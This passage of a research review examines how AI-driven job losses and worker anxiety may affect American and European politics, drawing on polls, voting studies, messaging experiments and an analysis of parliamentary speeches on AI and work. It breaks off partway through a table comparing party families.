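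Graduates vote at higher rates than people without degrees, which should make them harder for politicians to ignore. But the clearest job losses so far are among people aged 22 to 25, and Americans of that age vote less than older Americans. A 23-year-old programmer without a job also has more time to recover than a 50-year-old machinist with a mortgage in a town that had one large employer.

The consultancy McKinsey expects jobs to decline mostly in lower-paid work, rather than among highly paid professionals. In its forecast, *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the bottom two-fifths of the wage scale, mostly in office support, sales and transport. The forecast differs from the Tufts index partly because it covers other kinds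 of automation and other economic trends as well as AI. Even Digital Planet expects the losses in finance to fall more heavily on the industry's lower-paid staff, such as clerks.

This disagreement matters politically because programmers are concentrated in a few Democratic areas, while almost every county has receptionists, payroll clerks and sales staff, many of them without a degree. If AI mainly displaces these workers, the people who lose out will be less urban and less Democratic than those in the Wired Belt. Much larger losses would affect both groups. In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports that Anthropic's most extreme scenario has nearly one in five knowledge workers out of a job by 2030, but recorded job losses so far are nowhere near that level.

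### Why missing hires are hard to organise

When a factory closes, its workers know they have lost their jobs, and most of them live nearby. American employers with at least 100 workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing, so the union, the mayor and the local newspaper can react before it happens. But employers don't have to announce that they are hiring fewer people. If a bank cuts its hiring of analysts from fifty a year to thirty, twenty people a year miss out, but nobody can identify them. The applicants themselves can't tell whether they were rejected because of AI, high interest rates or a better candidate.

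Workers whose factory faces closure can also bargain over redundancy pay or occupy the plant. People a firm never hired share no workplace and cannot strike. They may even compete with one another for the jobs that remain.

Many of them will also leave the group. *Graduating into Disruption* found that the gap between exposed graduates and others narrowed with time since graduation, and that recent classes changed jobs more often. A 27-year-old who has found a decent job has less reason to campaign for 22-year-olds, and each new class has to start organising again. But graduates' grievance may outlast their unemployment, because employment and earnings among the most exposed had not fully recovered by the end of the study.

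Graduates have some advantages. People who took the same course often know one another, and many share the experience of student debt. Their parents may be angry too, particularly if the parents paid the tuition, and parents are more likely to vote than their children.

A fall in hiring can also affect people who already have jobs. Most of the routine workers who moved to the radical right in Europe were still employed. Their closest equivalent today may be a 45-year-old accountant whose firm hasn't hired a junior for two years.

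## What do voters think AI will do to jobs?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and more expected this in 2026 than in 2025. Far fewer workers fear losing their own job. Democrats now worry about AI more than Republicans do on most questions, whereas in 2023 Republicans worried more. People in both parties want the government to protect workers. Many Americans trust neither party to handle AI.

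### Your job, other people's jobs and what to do about it

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separately measured fear for one's own job, fear for jobs in general and support for regulation, which news reports often treat as a single "worry about AI". Interviewers surveyed 1,397 adults on 19–23 March 2026. They asked everyone whether AI was likely to increase or decrease "the number of job opportunities for people", or make little difference, and whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI. They asked the 800 people with jobs how concerned they were that AI "may make your job obsolete".

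| Group | Expect fewer jobs (%) | Workers concerned about own job (%) | Say government does too little to regulate AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 30 | 74 |
| Democrats | 78 | 24 | 88 |
| Independents | 73 | 34 | 80 |
| Republicans | 61 | 26 | 59 |
| Born 1997–2008 | 81 | 26 | 78 |
| Born 1981–1996 | 71 | 34 | 75 |
| Born 1965–1980 | 67 | 25 | 76 |
| Born 1946–1964 | 66 | 35 | 74 |
| Four-year degree | 73 | 30 | 80 |
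| No four-year degree | 68 | 30 | 71 |
| Household income under $50,000 | 72 | 30 | 74 |
| Household income over $200,000 | 63 | 21 | 75 |

The 70% who expect fewer jobs can be right even though only 30% of workers worry about their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but nine workers in ten would keep theirs. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, thinks people also find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to imagine losing out in it themselves.

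The party gap is 29 points on AI regulation and 17 points on jobs in general. It nearly disappears when workers are asked about their own jobs, and Republicans are, if anything, slightly more worried. The regulation question is partly about Donald Trump's government, so some of that gap would probably disappear under a Democratic president.

Some other polls do find a party gap in worry about people's own jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, found that 35% of Democrats but only 21% of Republicans worried that AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours. Among people who were working, the figures were about 48% and 31%. Losing some hours is a milder and more likely harm than having a job become obsolete, which may explain why more people worried about it, but not why the additional worriers were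 mostly Democrats. Quinnipiac's figures for workers in each party also come from small groups and could easily be off by several points. In an Axios-Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. The parties probably differ in personal worry, but by less than they differ over regulation.

In Quinnipiac's results, workers' concern about their own jobs varied more by sex than by party: 39% of women were concerned, compared with 23% of men. White-collar workers were more concerned than blue-collar workers (32% to 22%), which roughly matches their exposure to AI. Workers with and without a degree were equally likely to be concerned, but those without one were more likely to be "very" concerned (12% to 7%).

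The small effect of education is surprising because education now sharply divides American voters. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, surveyed 6,594 people in March and likewise found little difference by education among white respondents. Of those with degrees, 46% were optimistic about AI's future, compared with 41% of those without. Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents were more optimistic than either group of white respondents.

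Young people's answers vary with the question. People born after 1996 were the most likely to expect fewer jobs, but they were less worried than average about their own. In May, however, YouGov (2026) found that 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on. That wording covers a student's worry about a parent's job. YouGov also found a modest income gap, with 56% of people in families earning under $50,000 somewhat or very worried, compared with 47% in better-off families.

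### How worry has changed since 2023

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that 79% of Americans think AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. Most people already expected job losses in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, so they must have based this mainly on what they had heard about AI, not on seeing it take anyone's job.

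Younger people's views may be changing. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds in Gallup's survey who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share who expect it to increase them fell from 14% to 5%. In an August poll of young adults by Axios and Generation Lab, more than a quarter said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. People often can't know why a job was lost, so the poll is better evidence of what young adults believe than of what AI has done.

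Other pollsters who repeated a question also found an increase, though its size varies.

| Pollster and question | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup: fewer US jobs over ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Pew: fewer US jobs over twenty years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: fewer job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: workers concerned about own job | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |

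Comparing levels between pollsters is much less informative. In a CBS News (2026) survey of 2,064 adults in May, 18% said AI would increase the number of jobs. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, only 5% did. Pew recorded 14% as not sure, while CBS News's published answers add up to 100% with no unsure respondents, so some of its optimists may have had no firm opinion.

A stable average can also hide large changes within age groups. Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 52% were more concerned in 2026, the same as in 2023. But over those three years the figure rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64, so the younger group is now the more concerned of the two. A campaign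 planned around older workers' fear of new technology is probably based on outdated assumptions.

### Growth without jobs

Americans are more optimistic about AI's effect on economic growth than about its effect on jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on a CivicScience poll for Axios, which surveyed more than 7,300 adults online between 1 and 26 October 2026. The net score, the percentage of positive responses minus the percentage of negative ones, was +10 for AI leading to faster economic growth and −30.4 for AI creating more jobs.

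People who expect growth without jobs may be asking who will get the money. In YouGov's May poll, 64% thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone. Most Democrats and most Republicans held this view, but 48% of Democrats called such gains very unlikely, compared with 31% of Republicans. The gap between the parties is close to an ordinary left–right disagreement about inequality, which existing parties are used to arguing about.

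The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect American workers in its approach to AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said so. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, said he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night.

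The eight in ten who favor protecting workers may have different policies in mind, such as retraining, a tax on automation, a ban on driverless trucks or fewer foreign workers. The question didn't include what any of these would cost or who would pay. The parties also differed over aims that might conflict with protecting jobs. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on limiting environmental harm.

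In the same survey, 64% said AI development was moving too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreeing. A September poll that YouGov conducted for The Economist found a similar party gap over AI's risks. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks "very serious", compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Neither question was about work. Someone might think AI is moving too fast because of misinformation, cyberattacks or the possibility of losing control of it, so these figures don't measure fear of unemployment.

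### Which party do people trust?

Three polls taken within about a month gave different impressions of which party has the advantage on AI.

| Poll (2026) | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, published 15 September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Navigator, 1–5 October | 32% | 23% | 44% |

Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, points out that AI was the only issue in the Times/Siena poll on which Republicans led. But the lead was within the margin of error. AP-NORC's result was also practically a tie, but far fewer people chose a party. Of the 56% who didn't, 39 points were people who trusted neither party, and most of the others trusted both equally. The share choosing a party probably differs so much between the polls mainly because voters who don't much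 trust anyone on AI will often still name a party if a pollster encourages them to choose.

Democrats had a clearer lead in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked people to choose between Democrats and "Trump and Republicans". Only a third of respondents approved of how Trump was handling AI, so including his name may have reduced support for his party. Voters had a much weaker sense of which party to turn to on AI than on older issues. On AI, 44% trusted neither side or weren't sure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration.

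Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better at handling AI, and roughly three in ten in each party trusted neither.

In the Times/Siena poll, Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. Young voters already leaned more Democratic, so this gap doesn't show that AI has pushed anyone towards a different party.

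### Is the party gap opening or closing?

The partisan gap in concern about AI closed between 2023 and 2025. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew (2025). By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to the Pew Research Center (2025).

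Democrats then seem to have become the more worried party. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, and polls by YouGov, Annenberg and AP-NORC that year also found more worry among Democrats. These pollsters asked different questions from Pew's, so the size of the reversal is uncertain, but the agreement among all four is unlikely to be a coincidence.

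There is little sign that the party gap kept growing during 2026. Annenberg asked mostly the same people two questions about AI in February–March and again in June–July. The gap on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 24 points to 22, and the gap on whether AI would be bad for the country went from 7 to 5. Each survey had about 640 Democrats and 515 Republicans, which gives each gap a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so these changes are too small to be meaningful. YouGov found a 9-point gap on the speed of AI in May and AP-NORC found a 22-point gap in September, but the polls used different samples and methods, so the difference doesn't show that the parties moved apart over the summer.

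The parties may have changed places because many people followed their leaders. Joe Biden was president in 2021 and 2023, and Trump has since promoted AI enthusiastically. Navigator's results partly fit this explanation. The share of Republicans with a favourable view of AI rose from 47% in September to 54% in early October, shortly after Trump met technology executives at the White House and rebranded AI as "Super Intelligence". But 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about this, and Republicans' view in October was about the same as it had been the previous December, so the September figure may have been unusually low.

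Alternatively, Democrats may have become more worried because more of them do work that AI can do. If so, they should fear for their own jobs more than Republicans do. Annenberg found that pattern, but Quinnipiac didn't. Graduates should also be more worried about their jobs than other workers, but in Quinnipiac's poll they weren't. For now, leadership looks like the better explanation. A change of party in the White House would test it, because the gap should then narrow or reverse again.

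### Other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across all 25 countries (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). In 15 of the countries, the most common answer was "equally concerned and excited."

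Across the countries surveyed, older people, women, people with less education and people who used the internet less were especially likely to be concerned about AI. These aren't the people whose work is most exposed to it, which suggests that some of the concern comes from unfamiliarity with the technology, and that a country's general unease about AI doesn't reliably show how its exposed workers feel. In the United States, however, people under 30 had become almost as concerned as people over 65 by 2026.

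In Britain, a 2025 poll for the Trades Union Congress found that about half of adults were concerned about the effect of AI and other new technology on their job. That is higher than the 30% of American workers in Quinnipiac's poll, but the questions were quite different, so the gap doesn't show that British workers are more afraid of being replaced. A nurse who expects new software to change her shifts, for example, could be concerned about its effect on her job without expecting to lose it.

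### What a realignment would look like in the polls

A wide party gap in worry about AI wouldn't by itself be evidence of a realignment. Suppose a country has 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, and 120 people in each party, or 24%, fear losing their job to AI. The gap is zero. It could then open in either of these ways:

- **People change their minds.** Following their leaders, 60 Democrats start to worry and 60 Republicans stop. Nobody changes party.
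- **People change parties.** Nobody's opinion of AI changes, but 60 worried Republicans become Democrats and 60 unworried Democrats become Republicans.

Both scenarios end with 36% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans worried, so a pollster who interviewed a new sample each time would get the same results in either case. But only the change of parties could be the start of a realignment, and only if it lasted.

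A small gap between the parties in worry about jobs can offer more potential for realignment than a large one. If nearly everyone who feared for their job were already a Democrat, neither party could gain much by taking up the issue. Quinnipiac found that about a quarter of workers in each party are concerned about their own job, so either party could try to attract worried workers from the other. Independents are more worried than workers in either party and have the weakest party ties.

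But the issue would have to matter enough to change people's votes, and in July few voters ranked it near the top. In a poll published by Puck (2026), 2% of voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country, compared with 29% for the cost of living. Another 2% put AI second. The poll may understate the issue's importance, because someone worried about losing work to AI might have chosen "jobs and the economy," the answer 9% of voters gave. Even so, a voter who thinks of AI as part of the economy will probably judge the parties on their whole economic record.

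To find out whether people are changing their minds or their parties, pollsters need to interview the same people over several elections. Annenberg has so far interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, but its published results cover changes in their opinions and not in their party. Their answers on whether AI would be good or bad for the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two interviews, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers. Americans' party loyalties are usually much more stable, so someone whose view of AI conflicts with her party's is more likely to change her view than her party.

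## Does exposure to AI change votes or policy demands?

Only a few studies have linked AI to votes, and they measure AI hiring, exposure or worry, not displacement. In the United States, counties with more AI hiring moved towards the Democrats in 2024, relative to other counties. In western Europe, workers in occupations exposed to AI lean towards the mainstream right. In experiments, telling people about automation often changes how they feel about it, but usually does little to change which policies they want.

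### AI hiring and the 2024 election

Antoniades and colleagues measured AI hiring using millions of online job advertisements. For each occupation in a county, they calculated how much the share of advertisements asking for AI skills had risen. They then averaged these increases, weighting each occupation by its share of the county's workers in about 2009. Suppose analysts made up 10% of a county's workers, and the share of analyst advertisements asking for AI skills rose from 1% to 3%. If the share stayed the same in every other occupation, the county's score would be 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 percentage points.

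Across 2,715 counties, a rise of about one AI job per thousand advertised (one standard deviation) added an estimated 3.4 points to the Democratic share of the presidential vote between 2020 and 2024. That gain is relative to other counties. Nationally, the Democratic share fell by about three points.

Antoniades and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that voters rewarded the president's party, then the Democrats, for a good local economy. The estimated Democratic gain was largest, at about 5 points, in counties where Republicans had previously won more than 70% of the vote. In survey data, moderates in places with more AI hiring were less likely to be unemployed, thought better of the economy and approved more of Joe Biden. The second explanation is that AI jobs attracted graduates, who lean Democratic. In Democratic strongholds, the estimated gain was about 2 points, and the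 educated share of the population rose.

Either explanation tells us little about displacement, because a county scores highly when its firms advertise for machine-learning engineers, not when they stop hiring bookkeepers. The same hiring boom under Donald Trump should help Republicans if voters were rewarding the president's party, but Democrats if the cause was the arrival of graduates. Antoniades and colleagues also note that they studied an early stage of adoption, and that educated office workers could face greater risks later.

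The size of the effect is hard to believe if taken literally. In a county with 100,000 voters and 10,000 job advertisements, one standard deviation is ten extra AI advertisements, and 3.4 points is 3,400 votes. Ten vacancies can't change that many votes, so AI hiring must be a sign of something broader, such as a growing local economy.

The result could also reflect something unrelated to AI. Antoniades and colleagues adjusted for robots, Chinese imports and Covid-19, and they found no similar effect in 2016–2020, before firms widely used AI. But their shift-share design uses each county's own job advertisements instead of national trends, so local conditions could distort the result. For example, remote workers who moved to a county after 2020 might have attracted AI employers and also voted Democratic.

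### Exposed workers in Europe

In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Lall (2026) reports that western European workers in occupations more exposed to AI are less favourable to redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more favourable to the mainstream right. Lall argues that this is because these workers tend to expect AI to make them more productive and better paid, without an equally large increase in their risk of losing work. Someone who expects a pay rise has less reason to want higher taxes and a more generous safety net. This could also explain why these workers are less favourable to the populist right, which Lall describes as increasingly pro-welfare.

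Exposed jobs are often well paid, and well-paid people tended to favour the right long before AI. Lall added an experiment to the observational data, which makes the explanation more credible. But the explanation depends on workers expecting pay rises, so the pattern could weaken quickly if those rises don't come.

Other European research reaches a different conclusion about the radical right. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* uses European Social Survey data from 26 countries and finds that workers more exposed to AI are more likely to support the radical right. The interviews took place between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so these workers can't have been reacting to it. The study also measures exposure differently, by comparing what patented AI technologies can do with the tasks in each occupation. The choice of measure could matter a lot. *AI's Economy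 and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that existing models differ widely in which occupations they classify as vulnerable.

The two results may also differ because exposure scores group people who gain from AI with people who lose from it. *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution*, which draws on the same European survey, finds that the effect of exposure on support for redistribution and right-wing populists depends on whether AI complements the person's job. An architect who can now produce three designs in the time of one and a translator whose clients have switched to software may have similar exposure scores but opposite interests. Two well-run studies could therefore reach different conclusions if one sampled more architects and the other more translators.

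### Telling people about automation

One problem with these comparisons is that exposed workers differ from other people in many ways. Experiments avoid this by giving randomly chosen groups different information, so any later difference in their answers should come from the information.

In 2019 the political scientist Baobao Zhang tested whether people would blame trade and immigration less if they learned how many jobs automation threatened. In all three of her studies, people kept their views even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat, Axios reported in *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). The evidence also didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019).

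Zhang and Anil Menon ran a similar test on AI in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses. Each group got a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no forecast. Support for retraining, a basic income and other government responses hardly changed, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing work, perhaps because people found it more believable. AI has improved a lot since then, so people might now take a forecast of a few years more seriously.

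Information can also reassure people. Americans and Germans became less concerned after Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave them scientific findings about the likely effects of automation on work. Their policy preferences moved in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand. The small average effects in other experiments could hide similar opposing shifts.

*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the benefits of automation matter as well as the costs. About 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States read about a firm introducing new technology. One group read only about lost jobs and wages. Another read about some job gains, some losses and possibly lower prices. A third saw tables with specific numbers for jobs, wages and prices.

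People who learned about the benefits thought the firm's decision was fairer, particularly when the benefits were vague. In the tables, prices mattered most, and people were much more likely to call automation fair if it cut prices by 20% to 50%. But the three groups wanted much the same policies. All of them preferred retraining to alternatives such as a basic income, job guarantees and a tax on automation. This shows that the details made little difference to policy views, but because every group had read about a firm automating, it doesn't rule out an effect from news of automation itself.

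Prices also mattered in an experiment on generative AI with 6,000 Americans and Canadians. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues found that people cared about price changes at least as much as job changes, and preferred AI to moving work abroad. This preference was strongest among Democrats, who also worried more about AI in the 2026 polls. The two findings are compatible because someone can dislike AI and dislike offshoring even more.

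Some experiments changed participants' policy views. *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, based on a survey of about 4,300 American workers, found that raising people's estimates of the chance of losing a job to automation increased support for higher taxes and redistribution. Bad news about job losses also made them more likely to say they would join a union. In another experiment, Anelli and co-authors showed workers videos of language models doing the most common core task in their own occupation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that the videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

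Exposed workers' current experience is much more like watching software do their own work than reading a paragraph about automation in general. Zhang's results may therefore understate how people will react as they see more of AI at work. They are better evidence that a politician can't change many minds just by describing the threat.

### Would it help to campaign on AI?

Battiston and colleagues tested political messages in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Respondents read either no statement or one of three versions of an invented politician's statement about automation and AI. The optimistic version promised growth and new jobs, the pessimistic one promised to protect workers from job losses, and the balanced one combined the two.

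Among people who read no statement, 64% said politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But all three statements slightly raised support for specific policies on regulation, redistribution and education. People who read the pessimistic statement were more favourable to a tax on robots than those who read the optimistic one.

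Participants could then sign a real petition on Change.org. Of those who read no statement, 45% said they were willing to. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement reduced that share by about 3 percentage points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces its power to mobilise people, which could explain why parties have avoided it.

That conclusion is too broad. The 3-point fall came from the optimistic and balanced messages, so it gives a party a stronger reason to avoid praising AI than to avoid attacking it. Signing an online petition is also a poor proxy for voting, and only about 3% of participants signed one. Battiston and colleagues also found that the statements reduced polarisation, because pessimistic messages had more effect on people who had been positive about AI, and optimistic ones on people who had been negative. In a real campaign, people hear mostly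 from politicians they already like, so they may not hear the message that would moderate their views.

Candidates who promise to protect workers from technology may also gain less than those who promise to protect them from offshoring. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, tested support for such candidates, and Battiston and colleagues report that technological change did not win them votes the way offshoring did. As with robots, candidates have no foreign rival to campaign against, and the employer replacing workers may be a popular local firm.

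People's beliefs about AI already follow party lines to some extent. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would gain and lose from AI, then sorted them into four groups by their beliefs (Dolan 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). People who thought AI would harm consumers and replace workers' skills preferred policies that delay job losses. More optimistic people preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. If these groups keep matching the existing parties, Arnold Kling will probably be right that AI only adds an issue to an existing coalition's platform.

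Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found strong support for regulating AI in every country, with no significant difference by occupation or political ideology. They asked whether AI requires regulation at all, whereas the question that divided Americans by party was whether the current government is doing enough. Regulation won't divide workers exposed to AI from others unless the parties disagree about the details, such as whether employers may use AI to cut staff.

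### What a job provides besides pay

Compensation may not satisfy displaced workers if their jobs gave them more than money. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. The AI developer Google DeepMind supported the survey, and Jacobs is affiliated with the company and the University of Oxford.

Jacobs asked workers how much they valued various features of a job, then classified them by whether they most valued pay and benefits, purpose, community or status. The survey also offered them a guaranteed income if they quit. The first offer was 60% of their current salary, with benefits preserved, and later offers rose in steps to 120%.

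| What workers value most | Share of workers | Would refuse even 120% of salary | If made redundant on a basic income, would seek paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contribution | 33% | 23% | 46% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | 39% |
| Community | 23% | 17% | 46% |
| Status | 17% | 17% | 55% |

About three-quarters of workers would leave for their full current salary, but 20% would refuse even 120% of it. The share refusing was similar among low earners (21%) and high earners (22%), and slightly higher among white-collar workers (21%) than blue-collar ones (17%). India raises the overall figure, with 29% of workers in its unusually educated and urban online sample refusing, compared with 16% to 18% in the other three countries.

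Some people may have refused because they expected their pay to rise, but that was probably not the main reason. Young workers asked for the least, even though they have the most promotions ahead of them.

The classification probably understates how many people work mainly for money. About a third of those in the table gave their highest score to two or three motives. Jacobs broke these ties by choosing the motive for which such a high score was rarest, so people who valued pay as much as another motive were often placed in the other motive's group. Even so, the refusals are a problem for any party that offers a basic income as its whole answer to AI. A worker who would turn down 120% of her salary to keep her job won't think that half her salary makes up for losing the job.

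Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them would accept a somewhat lower guaranteed income. Feeling threatened may therefore make people easier to compensate, at least financially, perhaps because they expect to lose the job anyway. Alternatively, pessimistic people may expect less from both their jobs and any compensation.

#### Who becomes pessimistic about politics?

Workers who valued pay most were the most likely to expect AI to harm their country's political system. But pessimism rose more steeply with expected damage to jobs in their industry among workers motivated by purpose, community or status. Among those who expected severe damage, pessimism was 0.98 standard deviations above average for workers motivated by purpose, 0.96 for community and 0.84 for pay. In Britain, workers who expected such damage also believed more strongly that the system is rigged, especially those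 motivated by status or purpose.

Whether people who feel threatened by AI are more pessimistic about its effect on politics depends on how Jacobs measures the threat. People who felt more threatened by AI replacing their own job were less pessimistic. Many of them still expected AI to create work in their industry, including 54% of the status-driven workers who expected to be replaced. People who expected AI to damage their industry were more pessimistic, but this link is partly a product of the survey, since someone with a low opinion of AI will probably give gloomy answers about both jobs and politics.

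The survey found no significant link between expecting AI to replace one's job and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party, whatever the worker valued most. The European research on robots, by contrast, found that threatened workers moved to the radical right. Jacobs interviewed people only once, so the survey can't rule out a later shift, but in mid-2026 pessimism about AI had not clearly led to support for these parties.

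### Lost jobs or worried workers?

Workers who keep their jobs could matter more than those who lose them, because there may be many more of them. Suppose a state has 100,000 voters, and 30,000 of them do work that is exposed to AI. Of those, 3,000 lose their jobs and 27,000 keep them. If 10% of the displaced workers switch from one main party to the other, the first party loses 300 votes and the second gains 300, so the margin moves by 600 votes, or 0.6 percentage points.

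The other 27,000 exposed workers still have jobs. If worry leads 3% of them (810 people) to switch in the same direction, the margin moves by 1.6 points. If 1.1% switched, they would have as much effect as the displaced workers.

| Invented scenario | Change in margin (points) |
|---|---|
| 10% of displaced workers switch party | 0.6 |
| The same people stay at home instead | 0.3 |
| 3% of exposed workers who keep their jobs switch out of worry | 1.6 |
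| The same, but another 2% expect to gain from AI and switch the other way | 0.5 |

Previous research gives some reason to take each possibility seriously. In Kurer's study, routine workers were more likely to abstain after losing a job and to change their vote while they feared losing one. In Lall's study, workers exposed to AI expected it to help them, and such workers could offset much of the shift in votes among those who are worried.

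Trump won Wisconsin by about 0.9 points in 2024, so in this example worried workers alone could decide a close state. The result depends mostly on how many more of them switch in one direction than in the other. None of these studies has measured that number for AI.

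## What have parties proposed on AI and work?

Most parties that discuss AI and work want to speed up AI adoption. In 33 national parliaments, politicians rarely proposed unemployment benefits, a basic income or other compensation for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The radical left was the only party family that mainly wanted restrictions, and the radical right sounded much like the mainstream right. In the second half of 2026, American Democrats introduced several bills to prepare for heavy job losses, but none had become law by early December.

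### Finding 5,317 speeches in 1.5 million

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 parliamentary speeches from January 2023 to April 2026. They searched in many languages for words about AI, automation and algorithms, and found 19,411 speeches that used them. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to identify the 5,317 that connected the technology to work. Of those, 3,076 did so directly, for example by discussing jobs, pay or skills, while the others made a looser connection, such as through productivity.

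The model also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and labelled up to two of the speaker's proposed responses using four categories: enablement, regulation and restriction, training, and compensation. For example, if a member of parliament warned that AI would replace call-centre staff and asked for retraining and stricter rules on dismissal, the model would label the speech as describing a threat and proposing training and regulation. The model's input did not include the speaker's party.

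To check the model, a researcher coded 538 speeches by hand and agreed with it 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. The model scored 0.89 for threats and opportunities and 0.88 for responses, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels and where 1 is perfect. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and the score for responses fell to 0.83. The model is accurate enough for broad comparisons between parties.

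The initial search is harder to check. The study includes a speech about a call centre closure only if the speaker mentions the technology, so it probably misses some debates about jobs that AI helped to eliminate.

### Investment first, compensation last

AI and work is still a minor topic in parliaments. Speeches that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Together, these increases tripled the topic's share of all speeches, from 0.19% to 0.57%, or about one speech in 175.

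| Response | Share of responses mentioned | Most common topics |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement | 55.2% | National investment and growth; helping firms and public services adopt AI |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright and creative work; safeguards against displacement |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees; AI talent and research |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support; shorter working hours |

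When politicians discussed threats, 53.1% of what they said was about lost jobs and insecure incomes, but they seldom proposed paying the people affected.

The figure for regulation overstates their interest in protecting jobs. Copyright, creative industries and the media accounted for 36.1% of it. Safeguards against displacement accounted for only 27.2%, so they made up about 6% of all the responses mentioned (0.218 × 0.272 ≈ 0.059). Rules on algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight, which would affect how employers use AI to supervise staff, were about half as common. Chueri and Törnberg call this breakdown exploratory because it relies on software that grouped similar speeches.

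Coding errors can't explain why compensation came last. The study found about 125 mentions of it, and the share would still be under 5% if the model had missed the same number. The definitions could matter more. A tax on robots counts as regulation if it is meant to discourage firms from replacing workers, and retraining has its own category. A politician who proposed taxing robots to retrain laid-off workers might therefore appear to offer no compensation.

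### Where the party families stand

Party families differed little in how often they discussed AI and work, but they disagreed about what AI would do. The percentages below are shares of the speeches that took a clear view, adjusted for country, party and year. They can total more than 100% because some speeches mentioned both threats and opportunities.

| Party family | AI as a threat to work | AI as an opportunity | Main response |
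|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often than opportunity | Less often than threat | Evenly split between regulation and enablement |
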